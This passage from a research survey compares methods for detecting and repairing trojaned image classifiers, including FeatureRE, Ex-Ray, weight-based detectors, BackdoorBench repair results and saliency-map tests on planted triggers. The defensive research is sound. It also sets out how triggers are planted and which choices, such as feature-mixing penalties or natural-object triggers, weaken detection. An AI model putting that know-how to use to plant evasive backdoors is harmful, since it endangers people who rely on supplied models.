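Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved part of the search inside the network to deal with such triggers. Their method, FeatureRE, splits a classifier at its last convolutional layer. The first part, $A$, turns an image into features, which are numbers that record patterns in the image. The second part, $B$, turns the features into a label. A trigger that works on any picture has to override whatever else the picture contains, so they expected it to set a particular group of features to roughly the same values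 each time. In classifiers that they had trojaned in six different ways, triggered images did have similar values on the neurons most responsible for the trojan, while clean images did not.

FeatureRE searches for two things together. One is a function $G$ that alters images. This is itself a small neural network, so it can change every pixel and do so differently in each picture. The other is a mask $m$ over the features. The search sets the masked features to $t$, their average value on altered images, and tries to make the model output the target class $y_t$ whatever the remaining features are:

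$$\min_{G,\,m}\;\mathcal{L}\big(B((1-m)\odot A(x)+m\odot t),\,y_t\big)$$

Three limits keep the search from finding an apparent trigger in every model. The altered images must stay close to the originals on average, the masked features must vary little from one altered image to the next, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. FeatureRE flags the model if the trigger it finds sends more than 80% of clean images to the target class. This threshold is fixed in advance, so the decision doesn't depend on most of the other classes being clean.

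Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with K-Arm and with ABS, which looks for neurons that react abnormally when stimulated and then searches for a small trigger. For each kind of trigger, they trained 20 trojaned and 20 clean classifiers on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of the 40 models that each method classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Trigger | ABS | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
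|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Image filter | 83% | 50% | 93% |
| Slight warp | 78% | 73% | 93% |
| Different pattern for each image | 58% | 55% | 95% |

The older methods did as well as FeatureRE on patches. K-Arm scored 50% on filters because it missed all 20 trojans and cleared all 20 clean models. It caught 9 of 20 warp trojans, which is harder to explain because no patch resembles a warp. Perhaps some of these networks also respond to a small patch that nobody planted.

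The comparison included TABOR, a 2019 method that Wang, Mei and colleagues classify as a search for a fixed mask and pattern. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, lists it with detectors that use a technique for explaining a model's decisions. That technique did not help with distributed triggers, and TABOR correctly classified only 50% to 53% of the models in the last three rows.

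FeatureRE allows the trigger to cover the whole image, but still assumes that the average change is modest and that only a few features carry the trojan. Loosening the limit on image change from 0.05 to 0.35 reduced missed trojans from 2 in 20 to none, but raised false alarms from none to 3 in 20. The defender has to choose this limit without knowing the trigger, as with the anomaly index in Neural Cleanse.

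FeatureRE also assumes that the trojan's features are separate from the ordinary ones. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested this by training trojaned models with an extra penalty that mixed the two. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The penalty also lowered the models' clean accuracy from 94% to 87% and their attack success rate from nearly 100% to 94%. A buyer who knew what clean accuracy to expect might notice the seven-point drop.

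UNICORN, which Reese and colleagues also describe, extends the mask-and-pattern idea to more kinds of trigger. It treats every trigger as replacing some values with others, though not always pixel values. For example, a pattern that looks scattered across the pixels may be a simple replacement among the image's frequencies. UNICORN therefore searches for a way to re-express the image as well as for a mask and pattern. Across eight kinds of attack, the triggers it recovered worked on 95.6% of images on average. This is a good sign for distributed triggers, but it doesn't show how often UNICORN wrongly flags a clean model.

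### Checking whether a trigger is natural

Naturally similar classes cause false alarms in tests based on size, because a small mask may be enough to change even a clean model's prediction from one class to the other. Raising the size limit to catch larger triggers causes more false alarms.

Liu and colleagues use a different criterion for suspicious triggers. In a trojaned model, the features that cause the wrong label do not belong to the target class. One of their examples is a model that labels a cat as a bird whenever a butterfly is also in the picture. The butterfly may be large and may look different each time, but it isn't a feature of birds. Their method, Ex-Ray, takes a trigger that another method has recovered and checks whether its features are among the natural differences between the two classes.

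To find those differences, Ex-Ray swaps features between images. Let $g$ be the part of the network up to some hidden layer and $h$ the rest, and let $x_v$ and $x_t$ be images of the source class $V$ and the target class $T$. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest feature mask $M$ for which a swap exchanges the labels in both directions:

$$h\big(M\odot g(x_t)+(1-M)\odot g(x_v)\big)=T$$

$$h\big(M\odot g(x_v)+(1-M)\odot g(x_t)\big)=V$$

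If two people differed only in their noses, for instance, exchanging the noses would exchange the names a face-recognition model gives them. The smallest mask would leave out the mouths, because exchanging them would be unnecessary. The swap has to work in both directions because some changes make a model classify a cat as a bird just by suppressing cat features. Looking only at strong bird features would miss these changes, and a clean model would then seem trojaned.

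Ex-Ray computes one mask, $M_1$, from clean images of the two classes and another, $M_2$, from source images with and without the recovered trigger. It then calculates how much of the smaller mask the two have in common:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sum\min(M_1,M_2)}{\min\left(\sum M_1,\ \sum M_2\right)}$$

Suppose the hidden layer has five features and $M_1$ is (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). If a recovered trigger has $M_2$ equal to (0.8, 0.4, 0, 0, 0.1), the overlap is 1.2/1.3, or 0.92. The trigger uses almost the same features that already distinguish the classes, so Ex-Ray would treat it as natural. If $M_2$ is (0, 0.1, 0, 1, 0), the overlap is 0.1/1.1, or 0.09, and the trigger depends on a feature foreign to the target class. A search with few clean images can return masks that overlap little even in a clean model, so Ex-Ray also checks whether each mask can work in place of the other.

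Liu and colleagues used ABS to recover the triggers, then compared the verdicts of ABS and Ex-Ray. For triggers made by combining ordinary objects or people, as with the butterfly, accuracy rose from 58–70% with ABS to 83–88% with Ex-Ray, depending on the dataset. For fake reflections, it rose from 55–68% to 80–85%. For an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training images, it rose from 68% to 85%. ABS used the best possible size limit for these tests, which a defender would not know in advance, so the comparison if anything favours ABS.

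Ex-Ray had its largest effect on false alarms, which were the original complaint. On TrojAI models with patches and filters, it removed 78% to 100% of them, but it also increased missed trojans by up to 30%.

The first stage still depends on trigger size, because ABS needs a bound on the triggers it recovers. Liu and colleagues set this at half the image for combined objects and a quarter for reflections. Ex-Ray's verdict is based on the assumption that an attacker won't build a trigger from the target class's own features. They tested this assumption by using pieces of a dog photograph as triggers for the class "dog". Ex-Ray caught every trojan with the two smaller pieces but only half of those with the largest. However, the largest piece already caused models with no trojan to classify 70% of images as dogs, so an attacker would gain little from planting a trojan that used it.

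### Reading only the weights

A detector that examines only the weights does not need to search for a trigger or assume anything about its pixels. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the average size of the weights was no better than guessing at identifying trojaned models from a TrojAI round. This is somewhat surprising, since a trojaned network must react strongly to a small change in the input and so might be expected to have larger weights. A classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights evidently contain some trace of the trojan, though a less obvious one than a larger average size.

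Their own detector learns the trace from many models of the same design, each labelled as trojaned or clean, and treats every weight as a possible sign of a trojan. If the models all started from one public pretrained network, it subtracts that network's weights to leave only the changes from later training. It then rescales the weights, keeps the 1,000 that best separate trojaned from clean models, and fits a weighted sum of them. The value of this sum for a new model is its suspicion score.

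Models trained from scratch need another step because two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so a given position in the list of weights has no consistent meaning from one network to another. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the weights within each layer from lowest to highest. On digit classifiers from Mazeika and colleagues' competition, sorting raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.54 to 0.87. For models that started from a shared pretrained network, sorting mostly made detection worse, presumably because the positions carried information.

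In one experiment on trigger size, they trained 400 small classifiers of clothing images. Some were clean, and the rest had either a checkerboard trigger with a small total change or a watermark trigger with a small maximum change. A detector trained on the watermark models reached an area of 0.83 on the checkerboard models for one network design and 0.97 for another. A detector trained on the checkerboard models reached 1.0 and 0.99 on the watermark models. Without sorting, the four results lay between 0.45 and 0.63. The trace that the detector learned was therefore not specific to one kind of small trigger, at least in simple networks that all did the same task.

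The method of Huster and colleagues needs similar models to learn from, generally about 50, instead of an assumption about trigger size. In a TrojAI round where the test models differed from the training models in both data and triggers, its area under the ROC curve fell to 0.52, while the best competing method, a form of trigger inversion, reached 0.93. Huster and colleagues also suspect that a trojan is harder to detect in a network with much more capacity than its task requires, because it disturbs the ordinary weights less.

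Reese and colleagues describe a simpler check that can work without any training models. In most classifiers, the final layer has a row of weights for each class, which it applies to features that are never negative. A universal trojan has to make the target class score highest on triggered images of every kind, so that class's row tends to have unusually large positive weights. The defender adds up each row and tests whether one total is an outlier, much as Neural Cleanse does with mask sizes in its last step. The check depends on the trigger working for all source classes, not on its size. Row totals naturally vary more in some network designs than in others, so a collection of known models still helps in choosing the threshold.

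Neither approach produces a trigger, so a buyer who receives a high suspicion score from the weights has nothing to show the supplier and no direct way to confirm the score. This is one reason Reese and colleagues suggest using weights for a quick first screening and inversion for verification.

### Distance between the normal and the trojaned task

By January 2026, when Reese and colleagues published their report, trigger inversion had given acceptable results in more than half of TrojAI's rounds. One limitation they list is that it assumes the trigger is "consistent and small (in the feature space)". A warp that moves every pixel can meet this condition if it has the same modest effect on the features each time, so inversion can find some distributed triggers, as FeatureRE does. Reese and colleagues expect more trouble from complex triggers that adapt to the input, from several triggers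 for one target class, and from triggers that resemble ordinary data.

A team at Indiana University, whose work is included in the same report, tried to explain more generally what makes a trojan detectable. They compare the normal task with the trojaned task. The normal task is the mixture of images and correct labels that the model was meant to learn. The trojaned task is the mixture that the attacker in effect taught it, which also contains triggered images with the target label. The distance between the tasks is the smallest share of cases one would have to replace to turn either mixture into the other. The shorter the distance, the more a trojaned model resembles a clean one and the harder it is to detect.

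If 10% of the cases in the trojaned task were signs with the white square and the label "speed limit", and ordinary signs almost never had such a square, the distance would be about 0.1. Cases that are equally common in both tasks don't add to the distance. If a quarter of that 10% were such cases, for example ordinary pictures that already had the target label, the distance would be 0.075.

The team shows that four quantities set bounds on the distance:

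- how many inputs the trigger works on
- how much more common the triggered inputs are in the trojaned task than their clean versions are in the normal one
- how rare the triggered inputs would be without an attack
- how far the model's outputs on them depart from the normal ones

Trigger size is not on the list, but it can matter indirectly because ordinary photographs rarely contain an odd little square in the corner. A fork on a table is much larger and more common, and the analysis gives some reason to expect that it could be harder to detect if the target label is also plausible for the scene. A defender cannot use the bounds to judge how suspicious a particular model is, because calculating them requires knowing the trigger.

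An attacker might try training a trojan to respond only to the exact trigger pattern, as Mazeika and colleagues did. This should make the trojan harder to find, because one that also responds to rough copies of its trigger works on more inputs and departs further from the normal task. Outside a benchmark, though, a sticker seen from a slightly different angle might no longer activate such a precise trojan.

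## Benchmarks for removing trojans, and the triggers they use

A buyer who finds that a model probably contains a trojan may still want to use it, because they may lack the data or money to train a replacement. Mitigation benchmarks test ways to repair such a model, and BackdoorBench does this for image classifiers. Casper and colleagues had BackdoorBench in mind when they wrote that earlier work covers triggers humans cannot perceive. That description fits most of its triggers but not all, and people can easily see some that the benchmark calls invisible.

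### What BackdoorBench contains

The first version of *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attacks against nine defences. It used five kinds of image classifier and four datasets: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, German traffic signs, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of slightly larger photographs. It repeated each attack at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. Counting "no defence" as a tenth option, these combinations give 8,000 results.

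The extended version, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), also called *BackdoorBench*, has code for 20 attacks and 32 defences. The main experiments use 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defences, with 11,492 results. The team keeps adding to a leaderboard on BackdoorBench's website, and anyone can download the trojaned models to test a new repair.

Most repairs start from a finished model and a small set of clean images. Wu and colleagues set aside 5% of the training images for this, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. Four of the original nine defences start from the poisoned training data and look for the poisoned images in it. A buyer who has only the finished model could not use them, so the comparisons below leave them out.

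Each method runs at one fixed setting. In the supplementary material, Wu and colleagues say they used the settings each method's inventors recommended or, failing that, settings that reproduced the inventors' results. Some removal methods would probably do better with tuning, but a defender who has never seen the trigger cannot measure the ASR, and so has no good way to tune them.

### Which of its triggers are imperceptible

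The table describes the eight original triggers in a 32-by-32 image. The visibility labels come from Wu and colleagues. The amplitudes follow from their published settings, except for the warp's, which Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

| Attack and trigger | Area | Maximum change | Label | Varies by image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: white 3-by-3 patch in a corner | 0.9% | Up to 1 | Visible | No |
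| LC: patch on images that keep their correct label | A compact region | Adjustable | Visible | No |
| Input-aware: patch that a second network draws | About 3% | No special limit | Visible | Yes |
| Blended: cartoon picture at 20% opacity | 100% | Up to 0.2 | Invisible | No |
| SIG: wave pattern | 100% | Up to 0.16 | Invisible | No |
| LF: smooth pattern without fine detail | 100% | No fixed limit | Invisible | No |
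| SSBA: short text that a network hides in the image | 100% | Depends on the network | Invisible | Yes |
| WaNet: slight warp | Nearly 100% | 0.17 | Invisible | Yes |

The warp counts as varying because the same movement of pixels alters each picture differently.

By these labels, Casper and colleagues' description fits five of the eight triggers. The first of the three it doesn't fit is almost the same as the white square in the running example. The proportion is similar in the extended version, where Wu and colleagues label 12 of the 20 triggers invisible. An asterisk marks triggers that vary by image.

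| | Confined to a patch | Covers the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | BadNets, LC, Input-aware\*, Blind, TrojanNN, TaCT, BELT | Marksman |
| **Invisible** | None | Blended, SIG, LF, SSBA\*, WaNet\*, BppAttack\*, LIRA\*, PoisonInk\*, CTRL, FTrojan, ReFool, Adap-Blend |

BackdoorBench has no invisible trigger that is confined to a patch. With one exception, its visible triggers are patches and its invisible triggers cover the whole image. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a repair works poorly against a trigger because the trigger is invisible or because it is spread out.

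The labels are also doubtful. The key to the 2022 table defines them only as "visible" and "invisible", with no opacity limit or viewing test. For the extended version, Wu and colleagues compared clean and triggered images using several automatic measures of image quality and found little difference for most attacks. LF was one of the exceptions, although they label it invisible.

In Nguyen and Tran's test, people noticed blended pictures, wavy stripes and fake reflections more often than patches, although BackdoorBench labels attacks of these three kinds (Blended, SIG and ReFool) invisible. Only the fourth "invisible" kind in the test, the warp, was harder to notice than the patch. The comparison between the two studies is rough because the triggers' strengths may have differed.

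Casper and colleagues say in a footnote that the earlier benchmark studied two methods for reconstructing triggers, TABOR and Neural Cleanse. BackdoorBench includes Neural Cleanse, but TABOR is not among its nine original defences or the 32 in the extended version.

The mistake about visibility may come from the opening of the 2022 paper, which describes the danger as an "imperceptible backdoor". The phrase makes sense if it refers to the trojan, which a user won't notice when testing the model on ordinary images. It doesn't imply that the trigger is hard to see.

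### How the repairs work

**Fine-tuning** continues the model's training on clean images. These images don't contain the trigger, so they don't directly train the model to stop responding to it. Fine-tuning can still disrupt the trojan by accident if it changes the weights enough.

**Distillation** uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher. The original model then trains on the clean images again while also learning to focus on the same parts of each image as the teacher. BackdoorBench calls this method neural attention distillation. The method is weak when fine-tuning fails to remove the trojan, because the teacher still has it.

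**Pruning** deletes neurons that seem to belong to the trojan. One version, fine-pruning, deletes neurons that clean images hardly activate and then fine-tunes the remaining network. This makes sense if the trojan has its own neurons, like those Gu and colleagues found, which fired only when the yellow square was present. Adversarial neuron pruning instead disturbs the neurons' weights in the most harmful direction it can find and deletes the neurons most sensitive to this.

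In **unlearning**, the defender reconstructs the trigger, stamps the reconstruction onto clean images, and trains the model on them with their correct labels. Unlike fine-tuning, this directly teaches the model to ignore the trigger, or a pattern that acts like it. BackdoorBench uses Neural Cleanse for the reconstruction. If Neural Cleanse finds no unusually small mask, the defense treats the model as clean and leaves it unchanged.

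### Patches and distributed triggers after repair

The next table shows the ASR for PreAct-ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10. In each cell, the first figure is for a 10% poisoning rate and the second is for 5%. The figures come from the full results of Wu and colleagues, rounded to whole percentages.

| Trigger | Untreated | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Fine-pruning | Adversarial pruning | Unlearning |
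|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch (BadNets) | 95 / 89 | 1 / 4 | 2 / 5 | 57 / 17 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Patch, labels kept (LC) | 100 / 100 | 11 / 96 | 11 / 98 | 0 / 97 | 5 / 5 | 7 / 4 |
| Generated patch (Input-aware) | 98 / 90 | 2 / 89 | 2 / 97 | 0 / 53 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 90 |
| Blended picture | 100 / 100 | 96 / 99 | 98 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 2 / 12 | 100 / 100 |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 98 / 97 | 2 / 96 | 11 / 97 | 26 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 98 / 97 |
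| Smooth pattern (LF) | 99 / 98 | 78 / 94 | 48 / 94 | 99 / 98 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 98 |
| Hidden text (SSBA) | 98 / 95 | 75 / 87 | 77 / 89 | 84 / 87 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 90 / 86 | 17 / 31 | 23 / 50 | 1 / 26 | 0 / 1 | 8 / 86 |

Patches were much easier to remove than distributed triggers at a poisoning rate of 10%, but the gap was smaller at 5%. At 10%, the average ASR after fine-tuning was 5% for the three patches and 54% for the five distributed triggers. At 5%, the averages were 63% and 82%. Most of the gap disappeared because two of the three patches became almost as hard to remove as the blended picture.

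Fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points in any of these 16 cases. Distillation gave similar results to fine-tuning, as expected when the teacher is a fine-tuned copy. For the generated patch at 5% poisoning, distillation slightly strengthened the trojan.

Adversarial pruning was the most reliable of these methods and worked about equally well on both kinds of trigger. At 10% poisoning it brought every ASR to 5% or less. But it usually reduced clean accuracy more than the other methods did. The loss was between 5.5 and 8 points for the distributed triggers, and for the three patches it ranged from 0.3 points for the generated patch to 7.2 for the white one. Part of this loss is due to the experimenters' settings, which let the method reduce the model's accuracy by up to a tenth.

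Unlearning should depend most on trigger size, since Neural Cleanse looks for unusually small masks. As expected, it removed the white patch but not the blended picture. At 20% opacity, that picture has a mask size of 205, slightly larger than the largest square Neural Cleanse detected in Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign model, which had a mask size of 196. On another classifier, VGG-19, at 10% poisoning, Neural Cleanse instead reduced the blended picture's ASR from 99% to 2% and left the LC patch untouched. It also removed the hidden text from PreAct-ResNet18 at both poisoning rates, although that trigger covers the whole image and differs between images.

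Some of this may be due to chance, because the detection step in Neural Cleanse was very unstable when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments with five random seeds. The ASR fell sharply when Neural Cleanse detected the trojan and stayed high when it didn't. The results for fine-tuning were much steadier.

### Why a heavier attack can be easier to repair

Poisoning more images often made a trojan easier to remove by fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues studied this with the LC attack, whose ASR after fine-tuning was 96% at a 5% poisoning rate but only 11% at a 10% rate. Before fine-tuning, the model poisoned at 5% correctly labelled 99% of the clean images set aside for the repair, while the one poisoned at 10% labelled only 92% correctly. The first model therefore had little left to learn from those images, and its weights hardly changed. The second made more mistakes, so fine-tuning changed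 it more and disrupted the trojan.

The second model probably did worse on clean images for the simpler reason that its training data contained no clean images of the target class. LC poisons only images from that class, so that their labels remain correct. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, so poisoning 10% of them uses up the entire target class, and the model can learn to recognise it by the trigger alone. Its clean accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 93.9% for a normal model, which is close to the drop expected from nearly losing one class out of ten. Fine-tuning on clean images had to teach it that class again, and clean accuracy rose to 90.8%.

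The wave pattern also keeps the correct labels, and its results on this classifier followed the same trend. These two sharp falls in ASR may therefore reflect an exhausted target class more than a general effect of poisoning rate. But this explanation does not fit every result. On VGG-19, fine-tuning left the wave pattern's ASR at 98% despite 10% poisoning. The generated patch also became much easier to remove at 10%, although that attack changes labels and its model had lost little clean accuracy.

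Results also depend on the classifier. The table shows how fine-tuning affected the blended-picture trigger in the five classifiers of the 2022 version, at 10% poisoning.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy without a trojan | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 65% | 88% | 9% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 84% | 99% | 12% |
| DenseNet-161 | 87% | 99% | 82% |
| VGG-19 | 91% | 99% | 94% |
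| PreAct-ResNet18 | 94% | 100% | 96% |

The better a classifier was at its normal task, the more of the trojan survived. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning removes a trojan only when there are other mistakes to correct. However, the test covered only five classifiers, and the results for the white patch did not follow the same order. Its ASR after fine-tuning was 33% for DenseNet-161 and 1% for PreAct-ResNet18.

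Trigger size alone is therefore a poor explanation for which trojans survive. All five rows used the same trigger, picture opacity and poisoning rate, yet the ASR after repair ranged from 9% to 96%. In the larger table, the wave pattern covers over a hundred times as many pixels as the white patch, but fine-tuning removed both at 10% poisoning.

### What happens when only the size changes

A fairer way to test the effect of trigger size is to vary only the size. TrojanZoo, which Pang, Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, includes such a test and is the source of the earlier finding that one white pixel can be enough for a working trojan. It covers 8 attacks and 14 defences, and Wu and colleagues consider it the benchmark most similar to their own. Its experiments also vary the trigger's transparency and test whether a trojan survives when someone adapts the model to a new task.

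BackdoorBench also tests trigger size. Wu and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet18 with white corner patches one to five pixels wide, then applied adversarial pruning at several strengths. The last two columns show the results at the mildest strength.

| Patch | ASR, traffic signs | ASR, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 ASR after pruning | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 92% | 65% | 38% | 76% |
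| 2 by 2 | 94% | 90% | 18% | 83% |
| 3 by 3 | 95% | 95% | 8% | 87% |
| 4 by 4 | 97% | 97% | 5% | 88% |
| 5 by 5 | 97% | 98% | 6% | 90% |

A one-pixel trigger was nearly enough on traffic signs but much less reliable on CIFAR-10. This is probably because ordinary photographs often have a white corner pixel, from a bright sky or a plain background, but keep their correct labels, so the model is trained on conflicting labels for images with that pixel. The clean accuracy of the untreated models supports this explanation, since it was lower with the one-pixel trigger (88.8%) than with the largest patch (93.2%).

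Pruning worked worst on the smallest patch, where it was least effective at removing the trojan and did the most damage to the model. A stronger setting brought the results close to those for larger patches, reducing the one-pixel ASR to 2% while keeping clean accuracy at 81%. A larger patch thus gives the attacker a more reliable trojan, but the defender can remove it with less damage to the model. The averages for patches and distributed triggers suggested the opposite, that triggers with a smaller area were easier to remove.

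Small patches also need more poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 50 images in CIFAR-10, the blended picture reached an ASR of 56%, but the white 3-by-3 patch reached only 1%. At 0.5%, the picture reached 93% and the patch 50%. Wu and colleagues also found that networks learned the patch unusually slowly. They suspect that the patch is too small to survive the random changes made to images during training.

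A low ASR after repair is hard to interpret without the ASR before it. On EfficientNet-B3, for example, the white patch had an ASR of only 10% before any treatment, even with 10% of the training images poisoned, so there was hardly a trojan to remove.

### Scoring a repair

TrojAI's fidelity score takes the starting point into account. Suppose that a repair lowers the ASR from 0.95 to 0.10 and clean accuracy from 0.92 to 0.88:

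$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{0.95-0.10}{0.95}\times\frac{0.88}{0.92}=0.895\times0.957\approx0.86$$

The repair removed about 89% of the trojan's effect and kept about 96% of the accuracy.

BackdoorBench has a different summary, the defence effectiveness rate. It subtracts the loss of clean accuracy from the fall in ASR and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}})+1}{2}$$

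Each $\Delta$ is the value before the repair minus the value after it. In the example, the score is (0.85 − 0.04 + 1)/2, or about 0.91. The two scores differ more on bad repairs:

| Repair of the same model | Fidelity | DER |
|---|---|---|
| ASR falls to 0.10, accuracy to 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| No change at all | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model always gives one wrong class: ASR 0, accuracy 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

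Even a useless model can have a DER of 0.57. DBD, one of the defences that start from the poisoned training data, reduced VGG-19's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, which is what a model gets by always giving the same answer. The ASR was 100% for some attacks and 0% for others, presumably depending on whether that answer was the target class.

Vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, had a less extreme version of the same problem. In one of them, fine-tuning reduced the white patch's ASR from 94% to 9%, but clean accuracy fell from 95% to 42%. Fidelity for this repair would be about 0.40, although the repair would look successful to a buyer who saw only the ASR.

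Fidelity exaggerates small changes in ASR when the trojan barely worked in the first place. On EfficientNet-B3, the LC patch had an ASR of 1.6% before fine-tuning and 7.7% afterwards. This rise of about six points gives a fidelity of about −3.7 because the change is divided by the small starting ASR.

Neither score measures what the model does with triggered images once it stops giving the target class. The model might stop labelling a stop sign with the white square as a speed limit but label it as a no-entry sign instead, so the car would still respond to the wrong sign. BackdoorBench therefore also records robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly.

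Fine-pruning on the LC patch at 10% poisoning lowered the ASR from 99.9% to 0.4% and raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.5%. DER is almost 1, and fidelity is 1.05 because the formula counts the gain in accuracy. Yet the model labelled only 13% of triggered images correctly, because the trigger still caused errors even though it rarely produced the attacker's chosen label.

The extended version adds a score for this, the robust improvement rate, which uses the DER formula with the rise in robust accuracy in place of the fall in ASR. For the fine-pruning example it is only 0.57. Distributed triggers can leave the same kind of damage. After adversarial pruning at 10% poisoning, robust accuracy was 84% for the white patch but 61% for the blended picture, although the ASR was near zero for both. The blended picture obscures some of the detail needed for classification, so some of these errors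 may be unrelated to the trojan. Wu and colleagues also found that the right label was harder to recover in datasets with more classes.

### Whether the trojan is really gone

TrojAI began with detection and added repair when its sponsors extended the programme in 2022. Repair was meant to make an altered model fit for use again without greatly changing its accuracy. The final report divides the methods into rejecting suspicious inputs, cleaning inputs before they reach the model, and correcting the model itself. Only correcting the model is meant to remove the trojan. By January 2026, Reese and colleagues still considered complete removal unsolved. They concluded that repairs could reduce the threat, but that a defender could not be certain that nothing harmful remained.

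This uncertainty arises partly because benchmarks measure the ASR with the trigger that the experimenters planted, but a trojan often responds to other triggers too. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained with one hidden text was likely to react to many other texts of the same length, and that a model trained with a faint blended picture also reacted to a stronger one. A repair might therefore reduce the ASR to zero and still leave some of these related responses in place. Benchmark designers could check for this by testing repaired models with variations of the planted trigger. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test, and can measure only how much the repair has reduced clean accuracy.

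## Benchmarks with triggers that people can recognise

A buyer who doesn't know the trigger might be able to learn it from pictures of what the model responds to. Casper and colleagues built their benchmark to test how well this works. It compares interpretability tools, which show people some of what a network has learned, by whether they help a person find a bug in it. Natural bugs are hard to use for this because nobody has a full list to check the answers against, so the researchers planted trojans.

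The benchmark was designed to test tools for human oversight, so it uses perceptible triggers: a varied set of objects that most members of the public would recognise.

### Twelve trojans in one classifier

Casper and colleagues planted all their trojans in a single ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, by training it for two more passes over poisoned data. The data came from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They picked the target classes at random, so the pairings in the table are arbitrary.

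| Trigger | Type | Works on | Planted label | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar fur | Style | Any image | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
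| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin monkey | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural object | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural object | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural object | Any image | Mobile phone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural object | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

Casper and colleagues randomly shifted the colours of each 64-by-64-pixel patch, added noise and pasted it at a random position. The network therefore had to learn to respond to something like a strawberry anywhere in the image, rather than to one exact arrangement of pixels. The patch and style triggers had the same poisoning rate, one image in 3,000.

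For the natural-object trojans, the researchers changed only the labels. They used an existing object detector to find suitable photographs and relabelled about one image in 1,500 for each object. They consider these trojans the most realistic of the three types, because any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food, much as this one learned to associate them with cicadas.

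The natural objects activated their trojans much less reliably than the patches and styles did, probably because forks vary from one photograph to the next. Some photographs with forks may also have kept their correct labels, since Casper and colleagues set the detector's threshold to give the poisoning rate they wanted.

The network's clean accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, much more than the 0.3 points for the white square in the running example. But this network contained sixteen trojans, including four that Casper and colleagues kept secret for a competition.

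### Saliency maps on images that contain the trigger

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. If a network labels a wallet as an orangutan because of a green star, a good map should mark the star. Lin, Lee and Celik had already used trojans to test saliency maps in this way in *What Do You See?* (2020). In one of their examples, a yellow square in the corner made a network label a photograph of a harvester as a tench, a kind of fish. The square was obvious, but the saliency map marked the hay.

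Lin and colleagues tested seven methods on 36 trojaned networks, half of which had a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide as the trigger. They drew a box around whatever each method's map marked most strongly and measured the box's overlap with the real trigger. They also replaced everything inside the box with the original pixels and checked whether the network went back to the correct label.

These two scores can disagree sharply. On a ResNet50 with a 20-pixel square trigger in the corner of the image, the Grad-CAM method had an average overlap of only 0.16, yet replacing the pixels in its box restored the correct label every time, because the box covered the whole trigger and a lot of the picture around it. In another case, the box matched the trigger almost perfectly, but the few trigger pixels left outside it were enough to keep the wrong label.

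Lin and colleagues concluded that only one method, LIME, could uncover a whole trigger, but this holds mainly for small triggers. LIME hides different parts of the image, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Averaged over the three network designs and two ways of placing the square, LIME's box restored the correct label for 94% of images with the 20-pixel square, 84% with the 40-pixel square and 67% with the 60-pixel square. Larger squares were harder for LIME to cover completely, although people can see them more easily.

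Casper and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind, with 16 saliency methods on two networks. They used only the patch triggers, because a style trigger has no location to mark. For each of 100 images with a patch, they calculated the correlation between the saliency map and a map of the true trigger, with values of 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. A perfect map would score 1. A map that marked only half of the patch would score 0.69, and one that marked the whole patch plus an equally large area elsewhere would score 0.67.

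The baseline for these methods was an edge detector, which traces outlines in the picture. It doesn't use the network, so it would produce the same map for a clean network as for a trojaned one. It still gets some credit on this test because a pasted strawberry has many edges. Any method that examines the network ought to beat it easily.

Only one of the 16 methods, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion slides a small cover across the image and records how much the output changes at each position. Five others, including LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. On the project's website, Casper and colleagues add that a method that doesn't beat the edge detector could still be useful, although the edge detector is not hard to beat.

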